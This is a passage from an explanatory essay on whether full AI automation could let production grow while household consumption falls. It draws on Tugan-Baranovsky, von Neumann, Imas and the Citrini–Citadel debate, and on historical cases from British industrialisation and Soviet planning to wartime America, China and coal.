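The best-known recent version is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which the firm presented as a scenario, not a prediction. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies have replaced office workers with AI, the workers have cut their spending, and companies with falling sales have bought more AI to protect their profits. Unemployment is 10.2%, and labour's share of output has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Citrini Research calls the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore*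 (2026), the essay may have contributed to a fall in share prices that week.

In the scenario, weak sales don't slow AI spending, because companies pay for it out of what they save on staff. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, which is $15 million less in total. If its sales hold up, that $15 million becomes profit, and demand in the whole economy falls only if the owners neither spend nor invest it.

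### Machines as the market for machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued from 1894 that owners could keep investing forever. In a passage that Luxemburg quotes, he wrote that "capitalist production creates a market for itself". Firms need machines, fuel and materials, which they can buy from each other. He thought gluts occur only when industries grow out of proportion to one another, for example when there is too much steel for the factories that use it. If industries grew in proportion, he argued, total demand could rise while people consumed less.

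Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925) quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's most extreme case, in which machines replace every worker but one. That worker runs all the machines, which produce new machines and whatever the capitalists want to consume. If the capitalists prefer to accumulate, the economy can produce coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the mines are empty.

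It is arithmetically possible for production to grow while household purchases stay constant. Suppose 100 machines yield 30 units of output a year after replacing any that wear out, and each unit can be either a new machine or a consumer good. Households buy 10 units every year, and firms buy the rest as machines.

| Year | Machines | Net output | Bought by households | Bought by firms | Consumption share |
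|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 120 | 36 | 10 | 26 | 28% |
| 3 | 146 | 43.8 | 10 | 33.8 | 23% |
| 10 | 740 | 222 | 10 | 212 | 4.5% |

Firms sell everything they make each year, even though households never buy more than they did at the start. In one of Tugan-Baranovsky's diagrams, the wage bill falls by a quarter every year. If household purchases fell at that rate in this example, output would grow slightly faster, reaching about 44.6 in the third year, because more of it would go into machines.

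Luxemburg complained that Tugan-Baranovsky had treated a calculation on paper as proof of how the real economy works. Tugan-Baranovsky had to admit that total wages were rising in every capitalist country. Her objection was a good one in 1913, but it would no longer apply under full automation.

Karl Kautsky, a leading German Marxist, thought that looking only at the old industrial countries had misled Tugan-Baranovsky. Hundreds of firms may contribute to one shirt, including the makers of the rails and railway trucks that carry the cotton to port. A country that specialises in rails and engines may therefore seem to be producing machines for their own sake, even though those machines help to clothe people elsewhere. Kautsky also noted that the case of falling consumption relied on the special moment when a stagnant economy begins to grow.

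Tugan-Baranovsky's main evidence was that machine-making was growing faster than the production of consumer goods. Luxemburg accepted this but denied that it showed production had become an end in itself. She argued that a socialist economy, producing to meet people's needs, would shift towards machine-making even faster. It would use any machine that saved more labour than it took to build, whereas a capitalist buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. Her argument agrees with the result from the Ramsey model that a household interested only in consumption may still invest most of its output.

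Rosa Luxemburg's main objection to production that expands only to expand further was that it benefits nobody. She called it a "merry-go-round in thin air". Bukharin argued similarly that coal and iron must eventually go into railways, textile mills and breweries, which would produce a large quantity of consumer goods. If they were used only to produce more coal and iron, he argued, the last worker might as well do nothing.

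These replies show that such an economy would be pointless for people, but they don't show that it would stop. Bukharin did make one economic argument, that producing more fuel and machinery would require more workers, who would need to eat. This argument assumes that production needs human workers, so it too would fail under full automation.

### An economy in which food is only an input

The mathematician John von Neumann developed a growth model in the 1930s that has no consumers in the ordinary sense. It consists of production processes, each of which turns some goods into others. Workers' food and other necessities count as inputs, like fuel, and all other output goes back into production. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a maximum rate of steady growth, and that there are prices at which no process earns more than an interest rate equal to that growth rate.

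In a simple example, a machine and one unit of food for its operator can produce either three machines or three units of food in a year, and are used up in the process. The economy grows fastest if half of the machines make machines and half make food. Two machines and two units of food then become three of each, so the economy grows by 50% a year.

If robots can replace an operator, and building them takes as many resources as building half a machine, then a machine and its robots together equal one and a half machines. These become the equivalent of three in a year, so the economy can double every year. The fastest-growing plan now produces no food, because the first version included food only to feed the people production needed.

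The model therefore confirms that steady growth doesn't require consumers and that prices can support such growth. But von Neumann assumed that natural resources would never run short and that owners would reinvest everything left after necessities, without explaining why owners would want to.

### Why anyone would go on investing

In the table, firms can make 30 units in the first year and households buy 10. If firms expect good business and order 20 machines, they sell everything they can make. If they expect poor business and order only five, they sell 15 units and half their capacity stands idle. In both cases, the outcome matches what firms expected. Demand for machines can come from firms that already own machines, but only while those firms keep placing orders.

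Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, derived the modern theory of demand from the same equations that Tugan-Baranovsky used. In that theory, output depends on how much capitalists decide to invest and consume. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) presents Luxemburg, too, as more concerned with too little investment than with too little consumption. The Great Depression fits this emphasis on investment, since American firms cut their purchases far more sharply than households did.

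Mao argues that investment stops when it no longer earns a return, and that a shortage of consumers matters only if it eliminates that return. He attributes the end of past investment booms to growth's continued dependence on people. Cars, for example, raised productivity in other industries mainly by making people more mobile, and people came up with the next inventions. If AI could invent things and spread the gains between industries, firms might keep finding profitable things to sell to each other. That would remove one reason for returns to fall, but the return on a machine would still depend on someone wanting what it makes.

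If people had all the consumer goods they would ever want, an extra machine would be valuable only because someone else would buy it or its output, and that buyer would be relying on another. Such a chain can last a long time, as property bubbles do, but it breaks when buyers lose confidence. Demand would be more secure if some buyers wanted machines regardless of resale, as would buyers who accumulate capital for its own sake and firms afraid of falling behind their rivals. Governments can also keep ordering machines, as Soviet planners did. Patient savers would also keep investing if they expected to want more consumer goods later.

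### Imas's model of a collapse in demand

To find out when automation could shrink an economy, Imas built a model in which firms produce only what people buy. Some of this is baseline consumption, which people buy whatever their income. They also spend a fixed fraction of each dollar they earn, which is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. Output is then

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average spending rate)

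where the average weights each group by its share of income.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Average spending rate | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Prices fall by 30%, but baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Output drops by about 48%, although the economy could produce far more than before.

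The result is very sensitive to satiation. If cheaper goods raised baseline consumption to 80, output would not fall even if the labour share went to zero. If baseline consumption rose by only two units, output would start to fall once the labour share dropped below about 57%.

It also depends on Imas setting investment to zero in this version. Owners want to save most of their income, but with nothing to invest in, whatever they save reduces firms' sales. Income falls until total saving is zero.

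In a second version, firms can invest. Unspent income would normally push interest rates down until firms borrowed it, but rates can't go far below zero, because savers would hold cash instead. Before AI, investment is 15% of output. To keep output at 100 after AI, investment would have to exceed 50% of output, which Imas considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Without them, output falls to about 37.

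Machines that can build more machines might be such an investment. In the earlier Ramsey example with a 30% return and an η of 2, the household chose to invest 53% of output. Imas's collapse therefore requires owners who are tired of consumer goods and see no gain in owning more machines. If they still wanted goods, production would continue to serve consumption, at least their own, and if they wanted machines, production would grow while consumption's share of it shrank. Someone who expects machines to absorb most output is therefore predicting nearly the opposite of a demand collapse.

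Imas thinks advanced AI will "probably not" shrink the economy. For it to shrink, the labour share would have to fall a very long way, and even fast automation is likely to be gradual. People have repeatedly found new things to want, such as air conditioning and video games, and owners with money to spend would give firms a reason to invent more. Governments would probably expand social insurance or spread the ownership of capital before output started shrinking. Imas finds it hard to believe that all the necessary assumptions would hold at once, though any one of them might. Weak demand could still slow growth, and Imas stresses that workers could be much worse off even if GDP kept rising.

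### Citadel's reply to Citrini

The trading firm Citadel Securities answered Citrini Research within days with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by its strategist Frank Flight. Flight argues from the national accounts that measured output can rise only if some part of demand rises with it, so productivity and output can't both surge while total demand collapses.

A good objection to ghost GDP is that if firms are selling their output, someone is buying it. In Citrini Research's scenario, output shrinks for two quarters by the middle of 2027, which is consistent with collapsing demand, but Citrini insists in the scenario's 2028 memo that "the output is still there".

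Flight also argues that profits can still support demand. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but firms can reinvest profits or pay them out, and governments can tax them. Demand would stay low only if investment opportunities ran out and redistribution also failed. Computing power would also limit automation, because rapid automation would raise its price, and firms would keep workers wherever AI cost more. Flight adds that John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction of a 15-hour working week was wrong because people chose to consume more instead of working less.

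There was little sign of displacement when Flight wrote. In February 2026, job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. These early figures are a poor guide to what more capable systems will do. By the third quarter of 2026, the labour share was at a record low while consumer spending and output were both growing, which is closer to Flight's account than to Citrini Research's.

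The accounting argument doesn't show that consumption will hold up, because investment could supply all the growth in demand, as it does in the table of 100 machines. Flight's argument that the economy will not collapse therefore doesn't rule out machines absorbing a growing share of its output.

Workers could also gain little for decades without any collapse. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that some commentators compared the scenario to the "Engels' pause", the period of early British industrialisation when output per person rose but wages stagnated.

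### When automation can pay for itself

Workers are a source of finance as well as customers, since firms build machines partly with money that workers have put into pensions and bank accounts. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without it. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which

saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labour income ≥ cost of continuing automation

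Artificial labour is AI and robots that do work people would otherwise do. Firms can buy and accumulate it like any other capital. Its cost includes maintaining all existing machines and automating further tasks at some required pace.

Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and save 10%, and owners receive 40 and save 40%. Owners save 16 and workers save 6. If continuing automation costs 20, owners can't fund it without some of the workers' savings. Now suppose automation has cut the labour share to 30% and, because the new machines are not very good, has also reduced output to 90. Owners receive 63 and save about 25, so they can pay the whole cost themselves.

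This illustrates one of Edhan and Hellman's main results, that automation can become self-financing even while it lowers output. In their model, automating another task raises output only if there is enough artificial labour to produce more than the people it replaces. Below that level, automation lowers output but still moves income to owners, who invest it in more automation. This would be hard to sustain if owners could choose better investments, but the model treats the required pace of automation as given.

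An economy that reaches breakaway won't necessarily stay there. In the simplest version of the model, automating another percentage point of tasks costs five times as much when 90% are automated as when 50% are, because the remaining tasks are harder to automate. Owners' extra saving has to cover that increase, unless the required pace of automation slows.

Breakaway also doesn't have to make workers poorer. More artificial labour lowers total wages only if it is a close enough substitute for human labour. When a third of income goes to ordinary capital, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 3, at which a 1% rise in the relative cost of human labour leads firms to use about 3% less of it relative to artificial labour. Below 3, more artificial labour raises total wages.

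Edhan and Hellman also expect investors to start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because investors can foresee that wages will shrink and switching quickly is expensive. Workers could therefore lose influence as savers before they lose most of their income.

The model only partly answers Luxemburg's question. It shows who could pay for the new machines, but it assumes that firms sell everything they can make. An economy could pass the breakaway point and still suffer the slump in Imas's model if owners held cash instead of investing.

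### How falling wages could starve investment

In Edhan and Hellman's model, moving a dollar from workers to owners reduces total saving only if owners save less of it than workers would. *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes an economy where owners do save less, because they are retired. People work when young, save for retirement, and spend everything before they die. Each generation's capital therefore comes from what the young save from their wages.

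Some of the young write software and others provide personal services, which the model represents as prayers. When software starts to last longer, programmers are in demand at first, wages and saving rise, and the economy booms. But old code accumulates and does the work that new programmers would have done. Kotlikoff's example is chess, where nobody has needed to pay for a program that can beat people since one defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers move into personal services and push down wages there as well. The young then save less, so the next generation has fewer machines and buildings to work with.

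In one simulation Imas reports, national income rises by 7.8% after software improves, then falls to 4.2% below where it started. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages by 25%, even though there is more software than ever. When the young save a much larger fraction of their income, the same improvement in software leaves people permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) similarly found in *Robots* that better robots are more likely to hurt later generations when saving is low. In some versions of their model, small improvements reduced long-run welfare while large ones increased it, and policies that moved income between generations could make everyone better off.

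Kotlikoff describes this as demand limiting supply, because the young can't afford to buy capital. But *Robots Are Us* describes the reverse of the problem on Imas's island, where machines stand idle because their owners spend too little. In the paper, the old consume so much that society doesn't invest enough to replace its machines. Automation could fail this way, but it wouldn't lead to machines taking over the output.

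The assumption that owners spend everything before they die is also doubtful for the people who own most capital. Carroll found that the wealth of the richest Americans did not fall noticeably after 65. Kotlikoff reports that journals have repeatedly rejected the paper presenting the model as too conjectural. Imas points out that each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have a long time to respond. The model is more useful as a warning about an economy in which most capital belongs to ordinary savers who need to live on it.

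### What would settle the question

Interest rates and idle capacity would help distinguish a collapse in demand from growth led by machines. In a collapse, owners want to save more than firms want to invest, so interest rates fall towards their floor and machines stand idle. In Citrini Research's scenario, for example, the yield on ten-year US government bonds drops from 4.3% to 3.2% in four months. If firms were buying most of the output, factories would be busy and interest rates would probably be high, because lenders could earn more by investing in machines. A shortage of saving like the one in *Robots Are Us* would also raise interest rates, but the capital stock would shrink.

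Mao suggests watching for rapid GDP growth combined with high unemployment and low inflation, a falling consumption share, and profits that come increasingly from sales to other firms. The last sign can mislead, because a chipmaker that sells only to data centres still depends on households if the data centres sell to firms that serve households. Statisticians can follow such chains with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Growth would be independent of human buyers only if a rising share of sales never led back to household or government spending, even after allowing for investment that will serve people later.

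Economists could test for breakaway by comparing what owners save out of profits with what firms spend on maintaining and extending automation. If owners saved more than firms spent, this would show that firms no longer needed workers' savings to fund automation, but not that anyone wanted its output.

A long fall in household spending in a highly automated economy would be the best test of whether production can grow without human buyers. If firms then cut their orders to each other, as they did after 1929, production would still depend on human buyers. If orders for machines kept growing for years without a government placing them, Tugan-Baranovsky would have been right that production can grow while consumption falls.

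## What industrialisation and planned economies did to household consumption

No economy has yet run without human workers, but several countries have put factories, weapons or railways ahead of household consumption for years. British capitalists did so for profit, Soviet planners to catch up with richer countries, the United States government to win a war, and Chinese officials to meet growth targets. Most people in these countries kept consuming at least as much as before, but millions of Soviet peasants starved.

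### Britain, 1760 to 1860

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that British investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, the real wage rose by 123%, faster than output per worker. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

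Allen's explanation starts with who saved. Surviving household budgets indicate that workers on average saved nothing. Landlords saved about 14% of their rents and capitalists about 20% of their profits, so

investment share = 0.14 × rent share + 0.20 × profit share

The new technology created a large demand for capital. Each new job in a growing town required housing and roads as well as equipment, and employers could not easily substitute extra workers for any of these. Capital therefore became scarce, and its yearly return rose from about 10% to over 20%. Profits grew much faster than wages, and because capitalists saved part of their profits, investment grew too. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

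On Allen's figures, profits rose from 22% of national income in 1770 to 47% in 1860. Capitalists invested only about a fifth of those extra 25 percentage points and spent most of the rest on themselves or paid it in tax. So industrialisation shifted far more consumption between groups of people than it diverted to investment.

The fraction of property income that owners saved also showed no trend after the 1770s, although owners as a group became much richer. This is evidence against Carroll's model, in which people save a growing fraction of their wealth as they get richer. It isn't strong evidence, because more people came to share the property income, and none of them had fortunes like those that full automation could create.

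Rapid population growth made the pause in wages worse. When Allen simulates the same inventions without that population growth, wages keep up with output because the country has fewer new workers to house and equip. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025) also attributes wage stagnation to population growth.

### The dispute over British wages

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages lagged behind output but denies that workers' share of income fell. The disagreement with Allen is partly over measurement. Using Allen's method, Crafts finds that output per worker grew by 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. Using Allen's own price index, Crafts finds that wages grew by 18%, not 12%.

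The more important disagreement is about which prices to use. Suppose a weaver's wage stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change. The wage is now worth twice as much cloth, but a weaver who spends most of it on bread is hardly better off. To measure living standards, economists have to compare wages with the prices of what workers buy, but to measure labour's share of income, they have to use the prices of everything the country produces. Crafts had new data on these output prices that Allen did not have in 2009.

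| Share of national income | 1770 | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, according to Allen | 56.5% | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Labour, according to Crafts | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Capital, according to Allen | 21.8% | 25.9% | 38.5% | 47.1% |
| Capital, according to Crafts | 17.2% | 25.9% | 28.3% | 31.3% |

If Crafts is right, capitalists gained mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from about 22% to 8.5%. But Crafts's own table still shows a pause in living standards. Between 1790 and 1830, workers' earnings, adjusted for the prices of what they bought, rose by less than 5%, while output per worker rose by about 20%. Some of the difference went to foreigners, who bought British cotton goods at falling prices.

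Other researchers are more optimistic about wages. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, used the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows exactly how many days a year day labourers worked. Crafts reports that their series shows real earnings rising by 35% between 1780 and 1840. They also estimate that the working year grew from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution, so over the long run people consumed more partly by working more.

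Averages also hide what happened to people whose jobs machines took over. Handloom weavers earned 276 pence a week in 1805, after machines had made yarn cheap, but 75 pence by 1830, after power looms arrived. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

The think tank ITIF argues in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* that Engels' pause is a bad precedent for AI because productivity grew too slowly to produce large gains for anyone. That is a good reason not to use British figures to predict how quickly AI will change incomes. Allen's account of why the pause ended is more useful because it depends on machines needing workers.

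### Feldman's model of building machines first

Soviet planners deliberately gave capital priority. They could draw on Tugan-Baranovsky's argument that production can grow even if consumption does not. *Russian Revisionism and the Development of Marxian Political Economy* (Howard and King, 1989) reports that Bukharin accused Stalin of "applied Tuganism".

In the 1920s the Soviet economist Grigory Feldman worked out what such a policy would do to consumption over time. His model has one sector that makes producer goods, such as steel and machine tools, and another that makes consumer goods. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) gives their output as

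producer goods = a × capital in the producer sector

consumer goods = b × capital in the consumer sector

where a and b are constants. Producer goods can expand either sector, but once installed they can't move, since a steel mill can't bake bread. The planner chooses what fraction of new producer goods, e, goes back into making producer goods. If nothing wears out, the producer sector grows at a yearly rate of e × a. A higher e therefore means fewer consumer goods at first and more later.

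The example in the table starts with 10 machines in the producer sector and 90 in the consumer sector. Each machine makes one unit a year and never wears out.

| Fraction reinvested in the producer sector | Consumption after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 99 | 143 | 218 |
| 23% | 98 | 151 | 322 |
| 90% | 91 | 116 | 770 |

Raising the fraction from 7% to 23% reduces people's consumption by less than 2% in the first year, and by the fourth year they consume more than they would have otherwise. Even at 90%, consumption never falls below its starting level of 90, because the machines that make consumer goods keep running. Feldman's model therefore doesn't imply that building machines first must make people poorer than they already are. But machines in the example reproduce very quickly, and if they were slower, consumption would take longer to overtake what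 it would have been otherwise.

The model also assumes that there are always enough workers to operate new machines, and it leaves out what those workers eat. The first assumption was roughly true of the Soviet Union for about two decades, because the countryside had many more people than its farms needed. It would be true indefinitely under full automation.

### What Soviet industrialisation did to consumption

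*A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Allen's summary of the 2003 book *Farm to Factory*, puts the share of producer goods that went back into the producer sector at 7% in the 1920s and 23% in the mid-1930s. Allen's earlier paper, *A Multi-Sector Simulation Model of Soviet Economic Development* (1997), estimated an average of 16% for 1929 to 1934. The overall division of the economy's output changed much more. In older estimates by the economist Abram Bergson, household consumption fell from about 80% of output in 1928 to just over half in 1937, while investment roughly doubled, to a quarter of output.

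The Soviet state raised much of its money for investment from food. From 1929 it forced peasants to merge their farms into collectives, which had to deliver grain at low prices. It then sold food to town dwellers at much higher prices and collected the difference as a tax. It also exported grain to buy foreign machinery, sending about 4.8 million tonnes abroad in 1930 and 5.2 million in 1931.

Famine followed in 1932 and 1933, and between five and nine million people died. The Soviet Union still exported about 1.8 million tonnes of grain in 1932, enough to feed about seven million people for a year at 250 kilograms each.

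Allen calculates that the food available in 1932 averaged 2,022 calories per person per day, nearly the same as in 1929, when there was no famine. Allen concludes that the famine resulted from how the state distributed food, not from an absolute shortage. Historians disagree about the size of the 1932 harvest, so the calorie figure is uncertain, but whatever the true figure, the state exported grain it could have given to starving people.

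In *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940*, Allen estimates that total consumption per person rose by 27% between 1928 and 1937. Bergson, using less complete data, had found a slight fall. According to Allen, food supplies provided 2,900 calories per person a day by the late 1930s, up from about 2,500 in the late 1920s.

Allen agrees with earlier researchers that real wages fell in most urban jobs. Consumption per person could still rise because millions of people moved to the cities, where living standards were higher. Suppose 80 peasants each consume 1 unit and 20 townspeople each consume 2, for an average of 1.2. Then 20 peasants move to town, and urban consumption falls to 1.8 per person. Average consumption rises by 10%, to 1.32, even though the original townspeople are worse off and the remaining peasants have gained nothing.

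Allen also simulated what would have happened under other policies. Each row of the table adds one policy to those above it.

| Policy | Growth in output, 1928 to 1939 |
|---|---|
| Investment pattern of the 1920s, with firms hiring only workers who add to profit | 20% |
| More investment in producer goods | 44% |
| Output targets and loose budgets, so that firms hire more people | 73% |
| Collectivised farms | 81% |
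| What actually happened | 72% |

In the simulations, collectivisation adds only about 5% to output in 1939, and Allen finds that it reduced consumption per person. If the simulations are right, the Soviet Union could have industrialised almost as quickly without collectivisation, and so avoided most of the suffering in the countryside. In that case, giving priority to machine-making was largely separate from the policy that caused hunger in the villages, though the same government chose both.

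In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues reach a much harsher verdict. They compare Stalin's policies with a continuation of Russia's development before the First World War. Under Stalin's policies, people lost the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, then gained the equivalent of 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 who lived through both periods lost about 1% overall, not counting the harm from political repression.

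Allen's finding that consumption rose by about a quarter compares 1937 with 1928, while Cheremukhin and colleagues compare what happened with what might have happened instead, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. They disagree about how well Russia would have done without Stalin. Allen thinks the earlier growth depended heavily on high wheat prices, which collapsed between the wars, and that Russia would probably have stagnated like other grain exporters. In *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017), Cheremukhin and colleagues emphasise entry barriers and monopoly power as obstacles to development. Removing such obstacles wouldn't have required the state to take food from anyone.

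In all the estimates, the gains came late. A planner who weighs a 24% loss in one period against a 16% gain in the next treats both as happening to the same person, like the single household in the Ramsey model, but the people who starved to death in 1933 received none of the later gain.

Soviet leaders partly changed course after Stalin died in 1953. The new prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, promised more consumer goods, and from the late 1950s the state built apartments on a huge scale. In 1962 soldiers shot striking workers in the city of Novocherkassk after meat and butter prices rose. The following year the harvest was poor, and this time the government bought grain abroad. By 1970 people had about 3,400 calories a day, which Allen says was about the same as in western Europe.

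Heavy investment continued, but it achieved less and less. Once the surplus of farm workers had run out, there were too few people to operate new machines. By 1985 output per person had stopped growing.

### The United States in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the American government moved resources away from households faster than Soviet planners had. Household consumption fell from 69% of output in 1940 to 48% in 1944, according to the official accounts, while government spending, mostly on the war, rose from 15% to 48%. Private investment fell from 14% to 4%. Unlike in the British and Soviet investment booms, the resources taken from consumption mainly went into goods such as bombs and tanks, which would never help to produce anything for households.

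In the United States, production of some consumer goods almost stopped during the Second World War. Car makers built about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941 but only 139 in 1943, after the government halted civilian production in February 1942. Factories also stopped making refrigerators and radios for civilians, and the government rationed petrol, tyres, sugar, meat and shoes.

Even so, the official figures show total household consumption slightly higher in 1944 than in 1941. Output had grown by about three quarters since 1940, because the war put unemployed people and idle factories to work. The official figures are probably too favourable, since they use legal maximum prices and miss black markets and falling quality. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1992 that consumption per person fell by about 6% between 1941 and 1943. That would still be a small loss for a country devoting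 nearly half its output to government.

Factory workers' weekly pay rose by more than 80% between 1940 and 1944, partly because they worked longer hours, while official consumer prices rose by about a quarter. Since there was little to buy, households saved around a quarter of their after-tax income, much of it in government bonds. They therefore postponed some of their consumption and could spend the savings after the war.

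Production quickly returned to civilian goods. Ford resumed making civilian cars in July 1945, before Japan surrendered, and the industry built more than two million in 1946. That year, government spending was down to 19% of output and household consumption was back up to 63%. The factories and workers were still there, households had money to spend, and the government's goal of winning the war was one it could complete.

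### China since 2000

China shows how far household consumption can fall as a share of output in peacetime without making people poorer. According to official figures, it fell from about 47% in 2000 to 35% in 2010, while investment rose from about 34% to 47%. Output grew 2.7-fold, so household consumption still roughly doubled. Average pay at the larger urban employers about tripled after inflation, though this measure leaves out many migrant workers and employees of small private firms.

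Several things kept households' share small without anyone having to order them to consume less. State banks paid savers little interest and lent to companies at low rates. State-owned companies kept most of their profits. Local officials won promotion by achieving fast growth, which they could do by building roads, factories and housing. Families saved heavily for illness, old age and education because public insurance was limited.

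Some economists think the official figures understate consumption, partly because they put too low a value on living in a home one owns. Households also benefit from publicly funded schools and hospitals, which count as government spending. Correcting for either would raise the share by several percentage points but leave it far below the American figure of 68%.

The share has recovered slowly since 2010, reaching about 40% in 2024, similar to investment's share. Consumption in 2024 was probably five or six times its 2000 level. But a property boom had left many unsold and unfinished homes, and construction had been shrinking since 2021. Much of the earlier investment had produced neither useful capital nor later consumption.

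In its October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan, China's Communist Party called for a notable increase in household consumption as a share of output but set no numerical target. It listed modern industry first among its economic tasks and technological self-reliance second, ahead of domestic demand.

The target is hard to reach. In 2024 household spending per person grew by 5.1% after inflation and output grew by 5.0%, so consumption's share of output hardly moved. Raising that share from 40% to 45% in five years would require consumption to grow by about 7% a year if output grew by 4.5% a year.

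### Which restraints would remain under full automation

In all four countries, the people who set the goal needed millions of workers. British wages eventually caught up with output mainly because additional machines were of little use without people to operate them. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in Britain in 1810, and estimates for the post-war Soviet Union are around 0.4. Both are far below 3, the threshold above which artificial labour lowers total wages in Edhan and Hellman's example. With full automation, new machines would not need workers, so the process that ended Engels' pause could not end another one.

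Being needed for their labour never fully protected people. The Soviet state depended on peasants for its next harvest and still let millions of them starve while prioritising food for the industrial cities.

Diminishing returns also restrained investment, especially in the Soviet Union, where new machines added less output once workers became scarce. Robots that operated themselves would remove that cause of diminishing returns. Investment could still run into shortages of energy or land, or produce things nobody wanted, as it did with some Chinese property developers.

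People in charge could still decide to give consumption more weight. Malenkov and his successors did so, China's leaders say they will, and neither change required a shortage of workers. But governments often change course because they fear unrest, and a strike like the one in Novocherkassk would not disrupt production if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Private owners have less reason to change course. In Britain, capitalists kept pursuing profit, and workers gained because making a profit came to require paying higher wages.

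Whether the goal can be achieved also matters. The United States could stop making tanks once it had won the war, but someone who accumulates wealth to own more than a rival never reaches a point where the goal is met.

Converting factories back to consumer goods might be easier than in 1945, because general-purpose robots could switch from building robots to building homes. But finding customers could be harder, because American households ended the war with savings from several years of high wages, whereas people who had long since lost their jobs might have none.

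There is also no historical example of a consumption share as low as some models of AI predict. China's official share of about 35% in 2010 was exceptionally low for a large economy at peace, but it was still ten times the 3.5% that would keep consumption level after the economy had grown twentyfold. Nor did any of these countries grow at 20% or 30% a year for long. The closest was the United States in the early 1940s, when output grew by 17% to 19% a year for three years, and much of that growth came from putting unemployed people back to work.

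## How earlier economies moved energy and land between people and production

In the most pessimistic forecasts about AI and consumption, machines outbid people for whatever stays scarce, such as the fixed input in Korinek's model. Production has competed with people for land and energy before, with very different results. Coal gave both English industry and households more energy, while landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted thousands of families to make room for sheep.

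### The organic economy and coal

Before coal, nearly everything people used came from plants or from animals that ate plants. The historian Tony Wrigley called this the organic economy. In *The organic economy*, Warde (2024) estimates that firewood supplied about half of the energy Europeans used, and that most of the rest was food for people and fodder for working animals. Wool, leather and timber also came from the land, and metal depended on it because smelters burned charcoal made from wood.

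In a year, a hectare of land receives more than 50,000 gigajoules of sunlight, and an adult eats about 4 gigajoules of food. But plants store only about 0.1% of the sunlight, or 50 gigajoules, and people can't digest most of what grows.

Each use of land therefore left less for the others. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) gives the example of a growing iron industry, which needed more woodland for charcoal at the expense of the fields that fed the ironworkers. Moving more goods meant keeping more horses, and land that fed horses couldn't also produce milk and cheese. Adam Smith and David Ricardo expected growth to end with low wages and profits, as farmers turned to poorer land or got less from each extra worker on good land. Ricardo thought landowners would gain, because scarcity would raise their rents.

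England escaped by burning coal, plant matter that had built up over millions of years. The table shows Wrigley's estimates, from an article for VoxEU, of yearly energy use in England and Wales in petajoules. One petajoule of food would feed about 250,000 adults for a year.

| Source of energy | 1560s | 1700s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food for people | 15 | 27 | 68 |
| Feed for draught animals | 21 | 33 | 50 |
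| Firewood | 21 | 22 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 1,689 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 1,835 |

Energy use per person rose fivefold, from about 19 gigajoules a year in the 1560s to about 96 in the 1850s. Coal also saved land. Wrigley calculates that woodland would have had to cover the entire country to make as much iron with charcoal as Britain was producing by the mid-nineteenth century. In 1913 British mines produced 287 million tons of coal, which contained about seven times as much energy as all the country's plants could have captured even in theory.

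Food energy, however, rose only 4.6-fold while England's population rose 5.5-fold, so on these estimates each person ate slightly less. Coal did not replace horses either. Working animals ate more than twice as much in the 1850s as in the 1560s, because steam engines were of little use for ploughing or town deliveries.

Coal probably overtook wood and peat as a fuel in England by the 1640s, according to Warde, when the country still had plenty of trees. People switched because coal was cheaper, not because of a shortage. A miner could supply more energy than a woodcutter, and coal cost less to transport. Much of the early growth in coal use came from Londoners who burned it at home. Manufacturers could easily use coal to boil salt or heat dye vats, but they needed decades of trial and error to smelt iron with it, because its impurities spoiled the metal. Coal couldn't drive machinery until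 engineers developed the steam engine.

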